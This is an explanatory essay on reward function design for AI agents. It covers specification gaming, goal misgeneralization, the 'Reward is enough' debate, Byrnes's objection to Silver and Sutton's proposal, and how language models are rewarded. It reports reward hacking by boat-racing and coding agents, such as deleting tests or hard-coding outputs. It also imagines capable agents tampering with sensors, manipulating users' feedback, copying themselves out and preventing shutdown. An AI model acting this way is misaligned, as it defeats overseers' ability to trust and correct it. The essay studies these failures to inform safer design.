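# Reward Functions for AI Agents: Whether They Can Take Broader Forms, and Which

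## What a reward function is and the form it usually takes

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, acts, and a separate piece of code, called the reward function, scores what it did. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right moves in advance. Engineers have used this method to build champion players of Go, chess and poker, to control the cooling of data centers, and to refine large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents.

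A reward function is often only a few lines of code, but few other parts of the program have so much influence for their size. Some AI safety researchers therefore ask whether other forms of reward function are worth trying.

### States, actions and returns

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox explains the basic terms with a small grid of squares, one of which is the goal. The state is the square the agent is on, and an action is a move to a neighboring square. The agent's policy is how it chooses actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, which in Knox's grid is −1 for every move until the agent reaches the goal.

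What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time. Many programs count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose an agent can take one of two routes, each three steps long. The first gives rewards of 2, 0 and 10, and the second gives 5, 5 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first route has a return of 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1 and the second has 5 + 4.5 + 0 = 9.5, so training favors the first. If the rewards stay the same but $\gamma = 0.5$, the returns are 4.5 and 7.5, and training favors the second. Knox's grid has no discount, so its return is minus the number of moves, and the best policy is to take the shortest path.

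Because the world is partly random, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

A single reward is a poor guide to action. In chess, a designer might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, so nearly every move earns nothing. To choose well in the middle of a game, the agent needs an estimate of the return still to come, called the value function. Formally, the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy from then on.

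Agents learn their value functions by using each estimate to correct the one before it. Say the agent's estimate for its present square is 4. It moves, receives a reward of 1, and lands on a square that it estimates at 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate for the square it just left is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the old one was too low. The training procedure raises the old estimate by part of the difference, perhaps a tenth, to 4.42. Over many games, the reward for winning spreads backward in this way to the moves that made the win possible.

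### How much hangs on the reward

A program can learn a board game by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs are swapped and nothing else changes, the same program will get steadily better at losing. This takes skill because its opponent is a copy that is also trying to lose, so each side has to force the other to win. Othello played this way is called Anti-Reversi and is really a different game. Editing one line of the program would determine which of the two games it became superhuman at.

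Subtler mistakes are easy to make by accident. Knox changes the grid to reward what looks like progress, so that each move toward the goal earns +1 and every other move earns 0. Because the return now counts moves toward the goal, the agent does best by repeatedly stepping away and back without ever reaching it.

Knox gives a similar calculation for a self-driving car. The reward is +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 4 − 1 = +3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0. Each part of the reward function sounds reasonable alone, but together they rank the crash above the parked car, which is the opposite of how any passenger would rank them.

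Rewards mostly come from one of two sources. Some designers program a check on an outcome, such as a won game or code that passes its tests. Others train a neural network, called a reward model, on judgments by people or AI systems about which outputs are better, and use its score as the reward.

### The reward function, the value function and the agent's goals

"The agent gets a reward for winning", "the agent wants rewards" and "the agent wants to win" are different claims, and one can be true when another is false.

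The reward function is code that trains the agent. It scores what has already happened, and its only effect is to change how the agent behaves next time. Once training is over, the developer can usually remove it without affecting the agent's play at all. The value function is something the agent has learned, and the agent consults it beforehand, when it compares plans that it has not yet carried out. (Some training methods skip the value function and adjust the policy directly. The gap between what the training rewarded and what the agent learned exists there too.)

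In *Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a human example to show how a reward function differs from a learned value function. Byrnes holds that the brain also runs a kind of reinforcement learning, with an inborn reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. A person who has never taken a certain highly addictive drug may refuse it for fear of addiction. Taking the drug would cause their reward function to produce a strong positive signal, but their learned value function rates the plan as bad. The value function determines the choice because the person chooses before the drug can have any effect. Some people also change what their reward function will respond to. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, or a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone.

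Most readers will side with the person who refuses, but Byrnes asks them to consider the case as the programmer who wrote the reward function. The programmer is faced with an agent that foresees what the programmed reward would do to it, avoids that, and in some cases edits the reward function. The programmer would find it hard to predict what such an agent will end up pursuing. The reward function corrects the value function after each bad plan, but the correction comes too late for some plans, such as the agent copying itself to outside computers.

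An agent's goals are harder to define than either function, and researchers define them differently. Byrnes defines them as whatever the agent's value function rates highly when the agent considers a plan. Others look only at behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as competent pursuit of that goal, even if the agent doesn't represent or desire the goal. An agent can therefore be consistent with several goals at once, as long as they would all lead to the same behavior in the situations encountered so far.

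*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter that Byrnes revised in January 2026, also covers the designer's intentions. The designer writes a reward function that is supposed to capture those intentions, and the agent learns a value function that is supposed to match the reward, but either step can fail.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when the reward function fails to capture the designer's intention and the agent scores well in a way the designer did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. The agent's reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route and which does not depend directly on progress around the course.

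The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The boat race has the same problem as Knox's grid. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way. Designers add shaping rewards because an agent rewarded only at the finish line may learn very slowly. These rewards can change which policy is best, and here they made circling earn more reward than racing.

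The same problem still occurs ten years after the boat race. Developers now train coding agents to fix real software faults and reward them for passing hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways to earn that reward without fixing the fault, including deleting the tests, writing code that handles only the test inputs, and exiting early with a success signal. The paper focuses on another method, in which the agent searches its copy of the project for the true fix and reuses it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Even with no training on the task, the models earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

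Most authors use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for something models learn in training and "specification gaming" for what they do once in use. It treats reward hacking as one likely cause of specification gaming.

### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can also go wrong when its reward function is correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and received repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe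 those rewards and so had the information it needed to do better.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In the new situation the agent can still do what the designer intended, but its behavior fits a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. A failure from incompetence doesn't count, such as when the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. A stuck agent in this world scores about zero, while the agent that skillfully followed the wrong bot scored much lower.

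*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simpler demonstration. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the far end during training. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past the obstacles to the end of the level and missed the coin. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned identical rewards in training, and going to the end is apparently easier to learn.

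More varied training helps: the CoinRun agents failed less often when the experimenters placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not. However, the designer has to think of the right variation beforehand, and a capable agent will come up with plans that no training episode contained.

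Making the value function match the reward more closely does not always improve the agent, either. *The technical alignment problem* points out that a value function which predicted reward perfectly would rate very highly a plan to break into the reward code and set the score to its maximum. An agent with this value function would have generalized correctly by the definition above, but it would not be the agent anyone wanted.

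### The standard form

Nearly all the reward functions in these examples have the same form, called a scalar Markov reward. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal fits this form. The form and the way designers normally use it rest on five assumptions.

1. The reward is one number. A reward function for crossing road junctions, one of several that Knox quotes from published work, subtracts 0.01 for every time step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Safety and punctuality end up on a single scale, and the scale sets a price: leaving the time penalty aside, ten successful crossings make up for one collision.

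2. The reward depends only on the present step, that is, on the current state and action. This is what "Markov" means. A designer who wants to reward a robot for leaving the house only if it locked the back door earlier must first make "the back door is locked" part of the state.

3. Rewards add up over time, and the agent is to maximize the average total. Suppose, following Knox, that a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. That order is sensible. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so training prefers it to staying parked, and few car owners would agree.

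4. The reward comes from outside the agent. It depends on what the agent does and on the state of the world, and what the agent was thinking makes no difference. Byrnes observes that this holds for almost every reward function in the literature, with bonuses for curiosity as a rare exception. The mathematics is less strict than the habit, since a designer may count an agent's memory or its surprise as part of the state.

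5. The designer fixes the reward function, and it stays the same while the agent learns. Designers do revise it between training runs. If the boat goes in circles, they switch it off, add a reward for passing waypoints or remove the targets, and train again. The agent has no part in the revision, and the method works only as long as the agent cannot hide the fault or prevent the repair.

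## The claim that reward design is too narrow, and reviews of practice

Steven Byrnes has criticized this standard form most forcefully. In December 2025 he called for a new field of research on designing reward functions. He argues first that researchers neglect the subject. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, he says, will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Second, he argues that the people who do think about it consider too narrow a range of forms. His third claim, which is closer to a hope, is that some form nobody has found yet would make a powerful agent care about human welfare for its own sake. He adds that if no such reward function exists, that would be good to know too.

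A survey of published work can test the claim of neglect and partly test the claim of narrowness. It can't test the hope, because that requires someone to produce the reward function.

Byrnes's favorite of the neglected forms is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. He argues that rewarding honest behavior in practice means rewarding the agent for not getting caught in a lie.

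Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind research scientist who now runs Convergent Research, makes a broader version of the complaint in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. Training signals guide what a network learns, and they include both rewards and the error measures that language models learn from. Marblestone thinks the field has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals. He called this a personal hunch when speaking to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He said machine learning tends to use mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word, while evolution may have given the brain many elaborate ones. His essay mostly explains Byrnes's theory of the brain, so it isn't a fully independent opinion,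 though Marblestone was already arguing in 2016 that the brain has many specialized objectives.

Mathewson (2024), of DeepMind, complained in *The Reward Problem* that most research presumes a meaningful reward at every moment. That works in a game, where developers can build the reward into the environment, but they can't do the same in the real world. Even the famous successes needed more reward design than their short descriptions suggest. OpenAI's Dota 2 team combined many signals from the game, and experts on the game chose the weights. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, the agent learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's racing agent earned reward for progress around the track and learned to collect it safely by staying behind a fast opponent, so its designers added a reward for passing. Mathewson wants a different remedy from Byrnes. He expects rewards to keep coming from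 human judgment and mainly wants better ways to collect it.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The best-known defense of simple rewards is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Silver and colleagues go beyond the reward hypothesis, which is only about whether a designer can write a given goal as a reward. They expect that an agent pursuing almost any reward in a rich enough world will have to become intelligent.

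"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To earn it, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. The paper also draws some evidence from the game of Go, where researchers had long studied openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, learned all of these abilities as a working whole.

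The exact choice of reward may therefore not matter much for intelligence. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or found a corporation. They don't guarantee how quickly any of this would happen. They regard rewards with several objectives, or with special treatment of risk, as solutions to special cases, and prefer to work on the general problem.

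If this argument is right, it makes sense that a talented researcher would spend years on learning algorithms and an afternoon on the reward. But Byrnes could accept the whole argument and still worry, because it concerns which abilities an agent will acquire, not what the agent will use them for. He fears, for example, an agent that can found a corporation but wants only pebbles.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) noticed the same thing in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They compared the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips consumes everything on Earth to do it. Their main objection, though, is to combining several objectives into one number. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a weighted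 sum cannot select certain compromises, whatever the weights.

For example, suppose an agent can do a job in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the third scores 4 for each. If speed and care each get a weight of one half, the first two score 5 overall and the third scores 4. Any other split of the weights raises one of the first two above 5 and leaves the third at 4. So an agent that maximizes the weighted score never picks the third, even if it is the only one the user would accept.

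This is an objection to weighted sums more than to single-number rewards. A designer could wait until the job is over and give the agent the lower of the two scores as its reward, in which case the compromise would get 4 and both extremes would get 0. Proofs are needed to establish what one number per step can express in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also reversed the argument about special cases. A single reward is a list of rewards with one item, so a method that can handle lists can also handle single rewards, but a method for single rewards can't necessarily handle lists. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when the user's priorities change, because it has already been learning about each objective. It can also report which trade-off it made, while an agent with a single reward can only report that its action scored highest.

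On this basis they proposed a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent works out a set of good policies for different possible priorities, then selects and carries out the one that fits the current priorities. An overseer reviews the result and changes the priorities or the objectives if necessary. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, so it tries to reach a responsible human and, failing that, shuts down safely. They admit that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complicated for them to follow, and they do not promise that their scheme would keep such an agent manageable.

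Their rewards also still measure the outside world, but with more numbers. Byrnes's main objection, that the reward does not depend on what the agent is thinking, would apply as much to a reward made of ten numbers as to a reward made of one.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, two of the four DeepMind authors, is more specific about where rewards should come from. It argues that AI trained on human data is approaching the limits of what humans know, and that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience over months or years. Silver and Sutton see human raters as part of the problem, because a rater who scores a proposed cake recipe without baking the cake will mark down any good idea the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded rewards", which measure consequences, such as whether someone who eats the cake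 reports that it was tasty.

The world offers many such signals, including exam results, profits, energy use and heart rates. No single signal will make an assistant do whatever its user wants, so the proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns in the ordinary way to maximize a reward, which a separate neural network computes. This network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input, selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and outputs a single number. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network accordingly. A small amount of human feedback can therefore direct a large amount of learning that the agent does on its own.

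One of their examples is a user who asks for help getting fitter. The network might build the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. To illustrate the tuning with made-up numbers, suppose the network uses only steps and sleep, scores each from 0 to 10, and starts with weights of 0.8 for steps and 0.2 for sleep. A punishing program that scores 10 for steps and 4 for sleep earns 8 + 0.8 = 8.8. A gentler one that scores 7 and 8 earns 5.6 + 1.6 = 7.2, so the agent recommends the punishing one. The user complains of exhaustion, and the weights move to 0.4 and 0.6. The punishing program now earns 6.4 and the gentler one 7.6, so the agent recommends the gentler one.

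Silver and Sutton think the same process could catch much worse mistakes. If an agent were rewarded for paperclips, people would show concern long before it had used up the Earth's resources, and the reward function could change in response. They compare this to how people revise the targets they set for each other when somebody games them. They add that, as with human targets, perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

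### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents of this kind are coming, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) that their plan for controlling these agents would fail. He begins with the fitness reward. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent can attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. A capable enough agent could also force the user to exercise forever and prevent anyone from switching the agent off.

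Tuning the weights does not help with this. In the illustration above, an agent that tampers with both measurements scores 10 for steps and 10 for sleep, so its reward is 10 with any weights that add up to one. Byrnes imagines a system that can choose among reward functions built from a hundred signals and calls it a 100-dimensional snake pit. If every reward function in the space would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them makes no difference.

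User feedback has a similar weakness, because the agent can raise its score by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, but Byrnes thinks this only changes the target of the manipulation.

The objection depends on the premise that every reward function in the space is bad. Byrnes supports this with examples and offers to explain how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down. He concedes that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it. The network in the proposal takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, so it could in principle learn to lower the reward for paint shakers. But Byrnes expects an agent that can no longer use one trick to find the nearest one that the designer has not ruled out.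 He also considers rewards that cover only the next hour, which might remove the motive for taking over but would also remove the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want their agents for.

The two sides disagree most about timing. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice a bad reward function and correct it incrementally. Byrnes accepts that this works today and will for a while, but thinks it will fail fairly suddenly once agents plan well enough to treat the correction as another obstacle. Experiments on present agents cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides predict a long record of successful corrections.

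Silver has acknowledged the gap. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he described an agent that would notice human distress and change course, but said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and called for an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk, Sutton had also questioned why people feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes responds that the paper itself contains detailed reasoning about such agents, and that their motives deserve equally careful reasoning.

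Neither man appears to have published a reward function since then that meets the objection, though both have started companies to build such agents. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, as The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. He had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Both articles describe his plan for a system that learns without human data, but neither explains how he will choose its rewards. The company was still hiring senior researchers in September, when Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, described its aim as reaching superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build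 agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

The arguments so far concern future agents. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers already neglect reward design. They found that the standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, spends four paragraphs on how to design a reward when the designer has no ready-made measure of success. Byrnes's remark about textbooks is fair, then, for at least the most important one. Universities do teach the subject, though. A McGill University course includes a lecture on reward, and Knox gave a lecture on how shaping, discounting and trial and error each produce bad reward functions.

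The main part of the study is a review of 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. The sample included every such paper the reviewers could find at the top robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They studied 10 closely, mostly by writing to the authors for missing details, and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

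| Check | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving as well as the outcome (shaping)? | 13 of 19 clearly did, and 2 more arguably |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept a sensible level of risk? | 0 of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Can an agent exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
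| Does it leave out something that matters? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repairs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Does the paper describe the problem fully? | 1 of 10 did |

The shaping rewards included bonuses for staying in the center of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Both may usually encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the 8 closely studied papers that used shaping, none separated the shaping from the true reward, and only 2 acknowledged using it.

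For the second check, the reviewers compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. For the third, they calculated how often a car can crash before its average return falls below that of a parked car. With the same returns as before (10 for a successful trip, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash), five successful trips make up for one crash. If trips are 10 kilometers long and crashes happen halfway, a car that crashes once every 55 kilometers gets the same average return as a parked car. Any safer car, even one that crashes every 60 kilometers, gets a higher return than a parked one.

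This calculation was possible for nine of the reward functions. For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable.

Designers have an excuse for this leniency. In the example, demanding a million kilometers per crash would require a crash penalty of about 1,000,000, and an agent that faces that penalty from the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Also, one of the papers was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

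These are severe faults for published work, and they support the claim that reward design is neglected. They are weaker evidence that the available forms are too narrow. A reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car contains the wrong numbers, and a designer can correct them without leaving the standard form. The remedies that Knox and colleagues recommend also mostly keep to that form. They include measuring outcomes, keeping any shaping separate, and perhaps expressing everything in money.

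### How experts design rewards by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed people as they designed reward functions, whereas the driving review looked at finished ones. In a preliminary survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

The task is set in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, so it has to go back and forth between the food and the water. A reward function for this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A good one gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

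The researchers first ran 5,196 reward functions through the same simple learning algorithm with different settings. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate almost completely changed how the reward functions ranked. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A reward function can therefore look good because it suits one setting, and a designer who tunes it by trial and error may never find out.

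Then 30 people, mostly graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, each had an hour to train the best agent they could. Sixteen (53 percent) submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task. Most of these worked when food and water were in neighboring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. All but one of the 30 people added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn without it.

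People most often failed because they graded each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 0.3 for being only hungry. The best policy under this reward function is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking looks reasonable. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks several steps at −1. Overall, 83 percent of participants graded situations this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

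Booth and colleagues also report that 68 percent (15 of the 22 people they could assess) overfitted their reward functions, meaning that an earlier version did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The participants had chosen their own algorithms, and the researchers offered a bonus for the best results with those algorithms, so tuning a reward to fit one algorithm was a sensible way to try for the bonus. The errors behind the 53 percent figure are harder to excuse, because the best policy under those reward functions was wrong whichever algorithm was used.

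The study covered only one small world, as the paper notes. It is also not fully independent of the driving review, since Knox, Alessandro Allievi and Peter Stone worked on both. Still, the two studies used different methods and found the same habits. Designers tune rewards until the agent looks right, and they add hints that they may not need. Neither study could determine whether a form outside the standard one would have done better, because a count of what people do contains no information about what nobody has tried. Designers might have settled on the standard form because it is good enough.

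### Alternatives that already exist

One could reply to Byrnes that the field has already invented many other forms. Researchers have found kinds of reward shaping that provably leave the best policy unchanged. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto's textbook gives one of its agents a bonus for exploration, contrary to its advice elsewhere. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers which reward function the expert's behavior would maximize. Mathewson also lists rewards learned from written instructions, comparisons and simulated evolution.

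Some recent practice is also more careful than the driving papers. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies agents that search for documents to answer questions. Its reward is a score for the answer, from 0 to 1, plus a quarter of a score for how much useful material the agent retrieved, also from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always earns more than a worthless one. The researchers chose the weight after trying several on 3,840 saved runs. Even so, the bonus can rank a worse answer above a better one when the two are close. For example, an answer worth 0.6 with perfect retrieval earns 0.85, while one worth 0.8 with no useful retrieval earns only 0.8.

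Byrnes acknowledges that these methods exist. When a reader asked about inverse reinforcement learning, he said it belongs in the field he wants, along with shaping and curiosity, and that the field should invent more methods. But he doubts that inverse reinforcement learning solves the problem he cares about. When an agent builds its own model of the world, the concepts in that model have no labels, so the designer would first have to find out which of them, if any, stands for a human or for human values. He is also not convinced that it would be much of an advance for an agent to work out what a person wants at the moment and then want the same thing.

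This reply weakens the claim of narrowness for the research literature, which is more varied than Byrnes's pitch suggests. It weakens the claim less for practice, since all 8 driving teams that described their process had used a plain weighted sum and adjusted it by hand.

### Which agents the claim is about

Byrnes is mainly talking about agents that learn continually from their own experience and plan with their own model of the world, rather than language models, and he expects the field to return to such agents. One reason he gave in December 2025 was that a person learns to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and billions of dollars. The Decoder notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can go a long way. Marblestone grants in the Asterisk essay that if they are right, Byrnes's model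 of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

The distinction matters because Byrnes thinks language models get much of their decency from the first stage of training, rather than from a reward function. In that stage, a model learns to continue human text, so it comes to write what people tend to write. He is therefore willing, with caveats, to believe that a language model that seems friendly is friendly. An agent that learns only from rewards doesn't pick up human tendencies this way. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream and will queue if it wants some, but it doesn't acquire a wish to wait its turn.

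By late 2026 the strongest agents are language models that their developers also train heavily by reinforcement. Byrnes's reasoning suggests that his worry should grow with the share of an agent's abilities that comes from rewards. In April 2025 he described both that share and the ruthless behavior that came with it as small but increasing. But he was relaxed about the language models of the time. In the comments under his critique, he guessed that companies would soon train out the lying and cheating without new ideas, since a developer who catches a model lying can penalize it.

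Byrnes's guess that developers would be able to handle ordinary specification failures now looks optimistic, since coding agents and frontier models in grid worlds were still gaming their rewards in 2026. He had mostly set agents of these kinds aside.

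## How language models are rewarded today

After a language model has learned to continue human text, developers train it to be an assistant or an agent. This second stage is called post-training, and it relies largely on reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt. The state is all the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and usually the only reward comes at the end.

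Outsiders know about these rewards only from what developers publish. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, describe some of their methods in technical reports, and academic groups run smaller experiments. A technical report can establish that a company uses a particular form of reward at scale, but not that nobody uses another form, since a company that found a better reward might keep it secret.

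According to Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the core of the process has stayed much the same for years. The developer defines a reward $r$ that is a single number and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the better answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so the trained model gives it 88 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of about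 22,000.

The reward thus reweights what the model already tends to write, which fits Byrnes's view that language models get much of their decency from human text. The penalty preserves these tendencies less as $\beta$ shrinks. Strictly speaking, the penalty departs from the standard form because it depends on the model's own probabilities as well as its answer, but it measures only how far the model has moved, regardless of the model's goal.

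### Reward models trained on comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give consistent marks. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model to predict them. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the network scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that raters will choose A 73 percent of the time. The error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when a rater chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when a rater chooses B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total error over all the comparisons. The network can then score new answers without a human.

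Replacing the written rule with a learned one relaxes none of the five assumptions of the standard form. The reward is still one number assigned to the visible text.

The learned rule also picks up whatever else separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting and the quirks of the raters, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues note in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci, a widely used open set of comparisons, made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards, which the people who assembled the data presumably did not intend.

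### Means mistaken for ends

A comparison can mislead even when the rater is careful. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but if it has learned to treat vegetables as the goal, it will cook more vegetables instead.

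Much the same happens when people compare short clips of an agent's behavior. They approve of a clip that ends close to the goal, even though the agent hasn't achieved anything yet. They are judging partly by value, the reward still to come. The formula above, applied to clips, assumes that people judge only by the reward earned within each clip, so the learned reward ends up including value as well. Marklund and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This happens when each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data.

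Marklund and colleagues use a three-state world to show that such a reward can be disastrous rather than act as helpful shaping. In an illustrative version, the agent starts in a common state and needs 98 steps on average to leave it. It then passes through an intermediate state for a reward of −1, reaches the goal for a reward of 100, and returns to the start. A round takes 100 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step.

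Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with learned rewards for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung, where it kept receiving reward. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the reward.

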